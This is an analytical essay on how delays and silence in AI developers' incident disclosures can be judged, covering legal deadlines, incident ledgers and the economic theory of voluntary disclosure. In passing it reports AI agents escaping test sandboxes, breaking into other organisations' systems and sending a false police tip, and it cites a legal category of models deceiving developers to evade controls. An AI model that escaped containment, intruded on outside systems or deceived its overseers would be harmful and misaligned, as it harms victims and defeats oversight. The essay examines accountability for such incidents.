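### Police requests and legal review

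Police sometimes ask a company to stay quiet so that suspects don't flee or destroy evidence. Such a request can last as long as the operation does, so a typical length isn't much use as a guide. There should be a dated record of the request and an officer who can at least confirm that it existed. Observers should be wary of a company that mentions "law enforcement" without saying whether anyone asked for silence. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement and still published its own account three days after the intrusion ended.

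The argument for silence is strongest when a human attacker is still at large. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The company said it had detected the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation while banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities.

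Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on November 13, about two months after it detected the campaign and seven weeks after the stated investigation period ended. The report doesn't break down those seven weeks, which Anthropic could have spent on further analysis, consultation with officials or writing. Anthropic had less reason than usual to hide the incident, because outsiders had misused its product and the report let the company present itself as having caught them. If publication can take two months even when a company has something to gain from it, a similar delay in a more embarrassing case isn't strong evidence of concealment, provided that the victims were told early.

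The police argument is much weaker when a developer's own agent escapes during a test, because there is no suspect to warn and the developer can switch the model off. OpenAI didn't cite a police request when it explained its silence in the Medicare case.

Legal review is harder to assess because a company's communications with its lawyers are generally confidential, so outsiders usually can't check how long the review took. Lawyers check whether a statement is accurate, whether contracts or privacy rules restrict it and whether the law requires the company to report the incident. This should take a few days at most for a one-page warning, but a long technical report could need weeks. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI's September framework allows for an initial notice before an investigation is complete, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure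 obligations can delay the details.

Lawyers may also advise silence because a disclosure could invite lawsuits. Unlike a delay to check facts, which is logistical, a delay to keep potential claimants from finding out is strategic, even if the company's chronology lists it as "legal review."

Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators of the Hugging Face breach from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. Two people familiar with the investigation also described it to Seetharaman and colleagues as locked down and shaped by lawyers. Tight control over information is common after a serious breach, so it proves little. The claim that lawyers discouraged a wider investigation is more serious, because it would mean they were delaying the discovery of incidents, not just reviewing what the company says about them.

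### The 90-day custom in software security

In software security, delaying disclosure can protect the public. Under a long-standing custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the details become public afterwards. Publishing at once would teach attackers how to use the flaw while users had no defence. Without a deadline, though, the maker could leave the flaw in place, so the custom is to allow 90 days, a limit that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. If the maker hasn't released a patch by then, the team publishes anyway. It allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

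OpenAI follows a looser version when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't commit the company to strict publication timelines and says that OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent. OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent in some circumstances, such as when there is credible evidence of active exploitation or the maker doesn't respond.

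The custom applies well to part of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had found flaws in Artifactory, which other companies also use, and describing those flaws before a patch existed could have helped criminals. In IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Jack Nelson, chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, calls the public catalogue of software flaws a decent, though imperfect, reference point for disclosures about AI agents more generally.

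A researcher who finds a software flaw normally wants to publish it, and the deadline restrains a software maker that may not want to. After an AI incident, however, the developer whose system exploited the flaw is also the party that knows about it. If the developer decides when to publish, it may benefit from delaying.

The flaw has also already been exploited. Active exploitation is customarily a reason to disclose sooner, and OpenAI's own policy treats it as grounds for publication. Besides a description of the flaw, the victim needs to know what the agent read, changed or left behind.

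Some AI incidents also have no patch that would end the waiting period. A software maker can fix a particular vulnerability, but nobody has a dependable fix for misalignment. A developer that waited until its models reliably followed instructions might never disclose the incident.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrongly treated its own intrusion like a flaw it had found in someone else's product. Under its policy, OpenAI prefers to report flaws to security email addresses, so its staff wrote to the Services Australia address for such reports. That would be a sensible choice for an independent researcher, but the agency needed to hear from a company whose model had already broken in. The customary 90-day period in security reporting starts when the affected party receives the report and gives it time to make repairs, so it can't justify OpenAI's delay in sending the report.

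### Manifold's 70-day median

Knowing how long disclosures normally take helps an observer judge whether a particular delay is unusual. Manifold Security, a startup, has compiled a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. As of October 30, 2026, it listed 59 incidents dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told the publication that this was too long.

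SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) explains that Manifold sells software for detecting and responding to problems with AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in customers worrying about them. That is a reason to check its work, but the ledger covers public incidents and others can verify many of the dates. The choice of incidents matters more, because a different selection could easily have a different median. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a different definition and lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

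The entries in Manifold's ledger may not be independent. OpenAI's list had 19 incidents by mid-October. If nearly all of them are in the ledger, close to a third of its entries reflect one company's practices.

A bigger problem is that Manifold measures delay from the agent's first action, so its median includes both the time to detect an incident and the time to report it. The false tip to the Philadelphia police took longer than the median to become public, mainly because Anthropic was slow to discover it. A company that discovered an incident on the first day and then hid it for 60 days would have a shorter delay than Anthropic by Manifold's measure.

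The ledger also leaves out every incident that hasn't become public. This makes delays look shorter than they are, even if companies eventually disclose everything. Suppose ten incidents happen on day 0, and companies disclose five on day 30 and five on day 200. A ledger that closes on day 100 contains only the first five, so its median delay is 30 days. If it stays open until day 200, it contains all ten, and the median delay is 115 days, halfway between 30 and 200.

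Statisticians call this right truncation, and it must affect Manifold's most recent entries. An incident from September 1 could be in the ledger on October 30 only if someone had disclosed it within 59 days. Any incident in the ledger that happened after August 21 must have been disclosed in less than 70 days. The ledger is missing incidents from the same weeks that companies were still investigating or hiding.

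A fairer calculation would give every incident the same length of time to become public. For example, it could include only incidents that happened at least a year before the ledger closed, and count only disclosures made within a year of the incident. That would leave few of the incidents in Manifold's ledger, and no such calculation can include incidents that are never disclosed.

The median of 70 days overestimates how long companies take to report what they know, because it counts from the first action, and underestimates how long incidents stay secret, because it leaves out undisclosed incidents. These two main biases affect different estimates, so they don't simply cancel out. The median is mainly useful for showing that a total delay of two or three months is common among published cases, so a delay of that length is little evidence of any one company's motives.

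### Ordinary data breaches

Companies were slow to notice intrusions long before AI agents caused any. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* for 2025 gives an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. *M-Trends 2025*, from Google's security firm Mandiant, gives a median of 11 days from intrusion to detection. The figures differ partly because IBM's is a mean, which a few very long breaches can raise, and includes the time needed to contain the damage. Mandiant's median stops at detection, and its cases include ransomware attacks, in which the attackers reveal themselves by demanding payment.

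OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare intrusion, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip. Both delays are well above Mandiant's median but not extraordinary for an ordinary breach. However, an AI developer has an advantage over most victims of hacking. Its agents run on systems where it can record their actions and often their written reasoning, whereas a human intruder works from outside and tries to erase the evidence. The developer should therefore be able to detect its own agents' intrusions sooner if it checks the records as they come in.

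Neither figure covers the time between discovering a breach and telling the people affected. A breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, offers a rough comparison. Mixpanel became aware of an intruder on November 9, 2025, and gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later, on November 25. In the notice that Windows Central quotes, OpenAI says Mixpanel had also told it that an investigation was under way. Services Australia got no such early warning from OpenAI the following summer.

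## Reporting deadlines and what missing one shows

Typical delays show how long companies usually take to report, while a deadline sets a date by which an honest developer should have reported. Without a deadline, an observer has to guess how long an investigation ought to take, and the developer can always say that it needed another week. Legislators or regulators who set a deadline have already decided how long a first report should take, and a company that means to comply will organise its work around that date. Most honest companies will have reported by then, so those still silent afterwards are more likely to be hiding something.

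The effect can be large. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a company deliberately holds back 20% of its incident reports. With no deadline, perhaps 90% of held-back reports and 75% of honest ones take more than 15 days. If no report has arrived after 15 days, the probability of deliberate withholding rises only from 20% to 23%. Now suppose that the law sets a 15-day limit and that honest handling misses it 5% of the time. Suppose also that the company misses it for half of the reports it would like to hold back, and files the other half on time because it fears the penalty. If no report has arrived after 15 days, the probability now rises from 20% to 71%.

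Most of that jump comes from assuming that honest companies almost always meet the deadline. If they miss it a quarter of the time, perhaps because the security team has never heard of the rule, the probability rises only to 33%. A missed deadline may break the law whatever the reason, but it is strong evidence of concealment only if the company knew the rule applied and was able to comply.

A deadline also makes shorter delays less informative. If the limit is 15 days, careful lawyers may well use 14 of them, so a report on day 14 reveals little about motive.

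### What the rules require

Five rules matter most for AI developers in Europe and the United States. The trigger is the event that starts the clock.

| Rule | What a company must report | Trigger | Time allowed | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | No precise trigger | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | No |
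| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The same incidents, sorted by type of harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | As above | No |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Discovering the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services (in an emergency, a suitable authority) | No |
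| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A new state office for AI | Not routinely |
| US securities rule on cyber incidents | Material cybersecurity incidents at listed companies | Determining that the incident is material | Four business days | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes |

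The European day limits are in the code, not in Article 55. In *Fortune*, Nolan mistakenly attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to Article 55. This is an easy mistake because Article 73 of the Act does set day limits, but for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) explains that general-purpose models come under the separate duty in Article 55.

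What a late report proves depends partly on whether the developer signed the code. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, explains that developers may follow the code or show compliance with the Act in another way. A company that signed the code and reports a serious breach on day eight has broken its own commitment, and the Commission could reasonably ask whether the delay was undue. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it would miss no fixed deadline by reporting on day eight, but it would still have to report without undue delay.

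The reporting duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that stayed silent in the spring of 2026 may have had a legal duty to report, but it had less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring it.

The code's deadlines are short because the first report can be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to give the start and end dates (or its best approximations), the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and its response. The company can leave the root cause analysis until later, and it notes in the report any other information it doesn't yet have. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

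Under rules like these, an unfinished investigation is a poor excuse for sending nothing. OpenAI gave that explanation in the Medicare case, where it took at least 29 days to email Services Australia. A five-day limit like the one in the European code would have expired by August 17, and OpenAI sent the email 24 days after that date. Anthropic took nine days in the Philadelphia case, which would have missed a five-day limit but met a 15-day one, though a false tip on a web form is hard to class as a serious cybersecurity breach.

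The comparison isn't exact, because the code's deadline is for reporting to a regulator. None of the five rules requires the developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent broke into, although other laws may, especially if the agent reached personal data. A developer could therefore file every report on time without telling the victim, whose website might remain vulnerable.

### OpenAI's framework of September 2026

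In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared how the leading AI companies handled serious incidents and found no information about a reporting framework at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute it had plans for responding to incidents, with staff on call and thresholds for escalating a problem. Those plans were for controlling the damage, which a company can do well without telling anyone outside.

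The framework OpenAI published on September 16, 2026 filled part of the gap. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, it sets targets of six business days for the "ready for disclosure" track and 12 for the "minor investigation" track, while complex cases go to a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

OpenAI decides which track a case takes and whether to publish it. Senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a flagged case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express. The framework does not commit the company to publishing every odd output, which is reasonable because most would be of no interest. But an outsider who sees no report can't tell whether there was no incident, OpenAI judged one too minor to publish, or a case is still on the slow track.

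OpenAI said it acted partly because the industry had no explicit standard for what developers should disclose, and it hoped to start one. ITPro quotes its argument that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". OpenAI also thinks other developers may run into the same problems as their models improve. Financial Express reports that the company has stopped saving cases for a joint report and says it will publish some before it has fully fixed the behaviour, which removes two reasons it could easily have given for delay.

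Critics mostly object that the arrangement is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that legislators should expand the existing laws to cover every developer. OpenAI's record gives his objection some force. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders published them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI also said that its first six reports did not cover all the cases it knew about or reflect their full range of severity.

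Outside assessors don't clearly solve the problem either. In November OpenAI announced that four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which of its staff Apollo's assessors speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but it takes these conditions from Apollo's own announcement. The assessors may still learn a good deal about the models, but none of the arrangements Mother Jones describes gives them a say over which incidents OpenAI publishes, or when.

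The slow track is the weakest part of OpenAI's framework. It is the only track without a time limit, yet it can include cases that may have affected an outsider. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track. The European code, by contrast, generally allows less time as the harm grows, from 15 days down to two.

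OpenAI has a fair point that complex cases take longer to understand. The code deals with this by separating a brief first report from the full explanation, and OpenAI could set a deadline for the first without promising a date for the second. Its framework allows an early notice in slow-track cases, but the company hasn't promised to publish one. In the Hugging Face case, it published a notice about a day after it knew its agents were responsible.

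The two fixed targets are also hard to check. Six business days could run from the employee's flag, the investigators' assessment or the choice of track, and Gulf News' account doesn't specify which. The cases OpenAI published in mid-October included four incidents from June, at least one of which the company knew about before August. Even counted from the framework's launch, 12 business days ended on October 2. OpenAI either missed its target or had put the case on the slow track, and an outsider who doesn't know the track can't tell which. By contrast, the October 6 incident was on the company's list by October 16, within 12 business days of any possible starting point.

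A missed voluntary target is weaker evidence of concealment than a missed legal deadline. There is no penalty for missing it, so a company that is merely busy will miss it more often. But OpenAI chose these targets itself, knowing how long its investigations take. If it repeatedly missed them for embarrassing cases and met them for harmless ones, that would be hard to explain by workload.

### Triggers that a company can postpone

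A short deadline can still allow a long delay if it does not start when the incident is discovered. The US securities rule allows four business days, one of the shortest limits in the table, but they begin when the company determines that the incident is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company that discovers an intrusion on day 0, decides on day 40 that it is material and files on day 42 has met the deadline, although investors waited six weeks.

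When the SEC adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule in 2023, it anticipated that companies might put off deciding whether an incident was material. The rule requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, and the SEC gave the example of a board committee that deliberately postpones its meeting beyond the time it normally needs to convene. The rule prohibits such obvious stalling, but a company can still delay by repeatedly asking its staff for more analysis, because a conscientious company also gathers facts before deciding.

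New York's law has a milder version of the same problem. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 started the 72-hour reporting clock when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred. If companies and regulators use the second reading, a developer could strongly suspect an incident for weeks without starting the clock.

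A company can postpone a decision without planning to hide anything. Jason Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI's staff had treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter. When staff see a breach that way, nobody might ask the legal question, and a reporting deadline that runs from the answer would never start. Starting the deadline when staff know what happened works better here, because those who handled the breach knew that a model had caused it, whatever they called it.

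The European code's trigger is the closest to the detection date used here, and nearly the same, because the clock starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough to make the incident reportable. For the Hugging Face attack, the five-day period would have started around July 20.

Even this trigger does not start the reporting period until the company notices the incident. The 54 days when OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare intrusion would not count against any of the deadlines in the table. The code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents outside their own records, in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also help outsiders report problems to them. A signatory that missed a widely published account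 of its own agents' behaviour could therefore be at fault before its reporting period had started.

The code has one deadline that a company can postpone. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, and an incident counts as resolved only when the company has taken corrective measures. A developer that never settles on a fix for misbehaving models may never owe a final report. The updates due every four weeks partly make up for this, because they keep the regulator informed in the meantime.

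When a reporting deadline runs from the day a company decides that an incident is reportable, observers can ask for both that date and the date staff first knew that their system was responsible. If the dates are close together, whether the company met the deadline is a fairly good sign of whether it reported promptly. If they are a month apart, filing just after the decision is no evidence of promptness, and the company should explain what it learned during that month that changed its mind.

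### Incidents that no deadline covered

Many of the incidents of 2026 didn't trigger any US reporting deadline. California's law, the first of its kind in the country, took effect on January 1, 2026, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. A break-in at another company doesn't meet that description if nobody is hurt and the damage is modest.

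One other category in the law comes closer, covering a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading can be disputed, since OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. But a developer could honestly read the law as KQED does and conclude that it had nothing to file.

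Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but accepted that the work wasn't finished. California's governor had vetoed his first bill on the subject, and signed the second only after its authors softened it in response to industry opposition. The gap is therefore partly a political choice about how much to require of developers. New York's law isn't yet in force, so it won't help to judge the incidents of 2026. Johnston thinks none of the US transparency laws passed so far would cover events like the wiki incident.

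The securities rule excludes even more incidents. It applies only to companies with reporting duties to the SEC, and OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing when it published its framework in September. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both listed, but the rule concerns incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. When Google's models broke into other companies' systems in May, the damage was mainly to those companies. Even if some of it counted, Alphabet could plausibly have judged the episode too small to matter to investors, given its size. Google's silence from July until September therefore doesn't show that the company missed a filing, though it may deserve criticism.

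Europe's coverage is broader, but its limits are unclear. The code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, among the events with a five-day limit. But the AI Act's definitions take precedence where they exist, and the Act defines a serious incident in terms of death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A brief intrusion that damages nothing might therefore fit the code's list but not the Act's definition. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty covers models a company hasn't released, such as the experimental internal model involved in the Medicare intrusion. Under the code, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before it goes on the market, but the reporting duty is easiest to apply to models already on sale.

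According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, China also has reporting duties, which require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities. That requirement doesn't obviously cover an agent that breaks out of a test.

Doubt about whether the law covered an incident quickly weakens the evidence from a missed deadline. In the earlier example, silence after a binding 15-day limit raised the probability of deliberate withholding from 20% to 71%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance the law covered the incident, and that if it did not, companies behave as they would with no deadline. The same silence then raises the probability to only 24%. An observer should therefore establish whether the rule applied before drawing conclusions from the delay.

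Relying on a gap in the reporting rules doesn't show that a company acted in good faith. The absence of a legal duty to report removes one piece of evidence against the company, but it doesn't explain why the company told nobody. In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers' silence didn't mean they had none. Within two months, the public had learned of incidents at both Meta and Google.

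### Reports that the public never sees

Even if a deadline applied, outsiders may not know whether the company met it. Under the European code, reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, which must respect the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. The code provides for public summaries of companies' safety frameworks and model reports, but not of their incident reports. In California, incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests. The state plans to publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, which should show how many incidents companies reported but will be little use for dating any one of them. KQED notes that California makes hacked companies reveal data breaches but has no equivalent rule for AI incidents.

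A company can therefore stay silent in public and still comply fully. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German wiki until Reuters published the story, but it sent the European Commission a report on an undisclosed date. If the report arrived within the code's limits, OpenAI had been open with its regulator while keeping the public uninformed. If it arrived only after Reuters began asking questions, it looks more like a forced disclosure, one made only because an outsider has published the matter or is about to. Without the date, outsiders can't rule out either account.

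The report's existence is weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the matter. Filing it in Brussels does not necessarily contradict the company's public statement that the wiki activity was not a security incident, because the code covers several kinds of harm besides security breaches and states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious legal department might also report an event that it didn't think was strictly reportable.

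Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. OpenAI may have treated them differently because it was legally required to report to the EU but not to answer the letter from two members of Congress about similar cases. If OpenAI was disclosing only what the law requires, that would clear it of hiding the wiki incident from its European regulator, but it would support Bores' suggestion that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

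A regulator could show whether a company met the deadline without publishing any report. It would only need to disclose when the company became aware of the incident and when the regulator received the first notice, and the date of that notice is hardly a trade secret. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the code expects developers to track and document relevant information before an incident occurs, because it is easily lost or overwritten by the time they notice one. Signatories must keep those records for at least five years, so the date of awareness should still be available to the AI Office years after the incident.

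## What silence reveals when disclosure is voluntary

If no law requires a developer to disclose an incident publicly, and regulators keep their files confidential, the public may hear nothing. That silence could mean the developer had no incident, failed to notice one, or noticed one and kept quiet. Economists have studied this kind of silence since around 1980, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. They found that under strict conditions every seller except the one with the worst goods will disclose voluntarily, a result called unravelling, so buyers can assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

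### How unravelling works

Suppose each AI developer privately grades its safety record for the past year from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and that outsiders consider all five grades equally likely. A developer can publish its grade with proof or say nothing, and it wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible.

If everyone stays silent, outsiders expect the average grade, 3. Developers with a 4 or a 5 are better than that, so they publish. Outsiders then realise that only developers with a 1, 2 or 3 are still silent, and expect a 2 from them. Developers with a 3 now do better by publishing. The average among silent developers falls to 1.5, so developers with a 2 publish too. Only developers with a 1 have no reason to publish, and outsiders can infer their grade from their silence.

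Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see from its size that it holds up to 100. The seller knows the number and can't lie, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, and who might seem to have the most to gain from misleading people.

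Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but not falsify them. The salesman can always report everything, so whatever he says must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full facts would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so he could overrate some products only if he underrated others. Since no product is underrated, none is overrated either, and the buyer ends up with the same opinion as if the salesman had told him everything. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

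Unravelling depends on several conditions. The audience must know that the sender has the information and be able to verify it once disclosed. Disclosure must be free. The audience must also think about why a sender would stay silent, and lower its opinion accordingly. Everyone whose opinion matters to the sender must agree on which news is good. None of these conditions is fully met for AI incidents.

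### When the developer may not know

A silent developer may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, the manager sometimes has no information and can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. The audience can't assume the worst, because some silent managers have nothing to hide. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) call this the "benefit of doubt", which managers with bad news can take advantage of.

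The size of the benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let x be a developer's news on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better and all values are equally likely. The developer knows x with probability p, and if it knows x, it discloses only when x is above some threshold t. A developer whose news is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t equals the audience's estimate of x after silence.

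That estimate is an average over two groups. Developers that don't know their news make up a share 1 − p of the total, and their news averages ½. Developers that know their news and hide it make up a share pt, and their news averages t/2. Therefore:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

This is the uniform case of a condition that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives for any distribution. It simplifies to pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1:

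t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The table gives the threshold for three values of p, with two other quantities that follow from it.

| Probability that the developer knows (p) | Threshold (t) | Probability of silence | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The more likely a developer is to have noticed an incident, the less bad news it can withhold. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that it knows its news, it can withhold the worst 41% of what it might learn. If they are 99% sure that it knows, it can withhold only the worst 9%, because hardly anyone would believe that it knew nothing. Silence also becomes rarer and much more suspicious as this probability, p, rises. If p reaches 100%, the developer can withhold nothing and unravelling is complete.

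However, better monitoring doesn't reduce concealment at every stage. The probability that a developer both knows its news and hides it is 21% when p is 50%, 25% when p is 75%, and 9% when p is 99%. Concealment rises at first because a developer that has just begun to read its logs has more to hide, while outsiders still find it plausible that it doesn't know.

Applying this to a real developer means estimating p, which depends on the company and the kind of incident. OpenAI's staff were almost certain to notice when its agents caused an outage on its own systems in July 2026, but much less likely to notice when one model got into the Medicare portal in June. Silence is therefore stronger evidence of concealment when the incident was conspicuous.

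The value of p also changes over time. If OpenAI's extended monitoring works as the company says, its silence about an incident today is stronger evidence of concealment than its silence in July about the June intrusion was.

Outsiders can't inspect the monitoring, though, so they are unsure what happened and what the company knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* studies this problem, using the example of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives were still unclear a decade later. Unravelling fails in such cases even if the speaker can't lie.

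In the model, developers also have a reason to seem ignorant. Outsiders rate a silent developer at 0.41 if they think it had an even chance of knowing, but at 0.09 if they are nearly sure that it knew. A company with bad news would therefore like outsiders to doubt that it knew, and it could encourage that doubt by playing down its monitoring or by monitoring very little. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that earlier theorists had shown that sellers may avoid testing their products so that nobody can ask for the results. Doing this can also hurt an AI developer, because weak monitoring looks bad and lets damage continue. Observers should still be wary of a company that is vague about which of its tests it monitors, since the vagueness makes its later silences look more innocent.

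Jung and Kwon also describe a case in which the audience can tell that managers had been withholding something. Outsiders learn bad news independently, and the managers then disclose information showing that things are less bad than people feared. Suppose p is 90%, so outsiders rate a silent developer at 0.24. A developer whose news is 0.15 stays quiet. If a newspaper story then lowers the rating to 0.10, the developer gains by revealing the 0.15. A company that responds to a story within hours with detailed evidence that the damage was small probably had that evidence already. If the response takes two weeks, the company could have collected the evidence after the story appeared.

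### When disclosure is costly

In Verrecchia's 1983 model, by contrast, the audience knows that the sender has the information, but disclosing it costs a fixed amount, c. The sender discloses only if the improvement in the audience's opinion is worth more than c. With news spread evenly from 0 to 1, Smith's version of the condition becomes t − c = t/2, so the threshold is 2c. The worst 20% of news stays hidden at a cost of 0.1, rising to 60% at a cost of 0.3, which includes some news that is better than average. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

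In Dye's model the disclosure threshold is always below the average, so the possibility that a company has no news can't explain why companies withhold moderately good news. Disclosure costs can explain it, and they also produce silence that isn't concealment. With a cost of 0.1, outsiders rate silent developers at 0.1. Developers with news below 0.1 gain from being overrated. Those between 0.1 and 0.2 are underrated, but disclosing would improve their ratings too little to justify the cost. Half of the silent developers are therefore saving money rather than avoiding outsiders' reactions.

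For an AI developer, the relevant burdens of disclosure are those it would bear even if the news were good, such as staff time, legal checks, and the risk of giving away security details or training methods. Losing customers who dislike the news does not count, because that is a reaction to the news itself. A company that calls disclosure "too costly" because customers would leave is describing a motive for concealment.

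These costs are usually small for a short notice, such as OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack. A full technical report costs much more, and Dye's distinction between proprietary and other information suggests which parts a company might reasonably leave out. Proprietary information is anything whose disclosure could change the company's future earnings. That may well include how a model was trained, but it usually doesn't include the fact that the model broke into a website, except for the effect of any lawsuits or lost business that would follow.

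Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that the cost of disclosure shouldn't be the same for good and bad news. The criticism applies to AI incidents because a serious one needs more legal work and is more likely to end in court. If bad news is the most expensive to disclose, developers with mild incidents will be more willing to disclose them, and outsiders should think worse of developers who stay silent than the simple model implies.

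Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later result that the threshold for disclosure falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does the company more harm. Silence during the first days of an investigation, when the company has only a rough idea of what happened, therefore reveals less than silence after the investigation ends.

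Disclosure costs may also lead a company to adopt a general policy of silence. In the model, the audience is right on average whether or not companies disclose, so companies gain nothing overall by spending money on disclosure. Smith points out that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. OpenAI's former practice of treating misalignment as a research matter could have come from similar thinking. If the company would have stayed silent whatever happened, outsiders can learn nothing about any one incident from its silence. But they have to believe it would have followed the policy even when it had good news to announce.

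### When good news is hard to prove

Unravelling begins with the companies that have the best news. For incidents, the best news is that none occurred, which is very hard to prove. People readily believe a developer that admits to a break-in, since it has little reason to invent one and the victim can often confirm it. But to believe a developer that claims a clean record, they have to trust its private logs and how carefully it searched them. Milgrom acknowledges that his proof assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

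Suppose that a grade of 5 means a clean record and that nobody can prove one, so others can't tell developers with a 5 from silent ones. If the five grades are equally common, developers with a 3 or a 4 still publish. The silent developers then have a 1, a 2 or a 5, which average about 2.7, so a developer with a 2 does better by staying silent. Now suppose that 80% of developers have a 5 and 5% have each of the other grades. If nobody publishes, the average among silent developers is 4.5, which is higher than any grade a developer could prove by publishing. Every developer therefore stays silent, including those with a 1.

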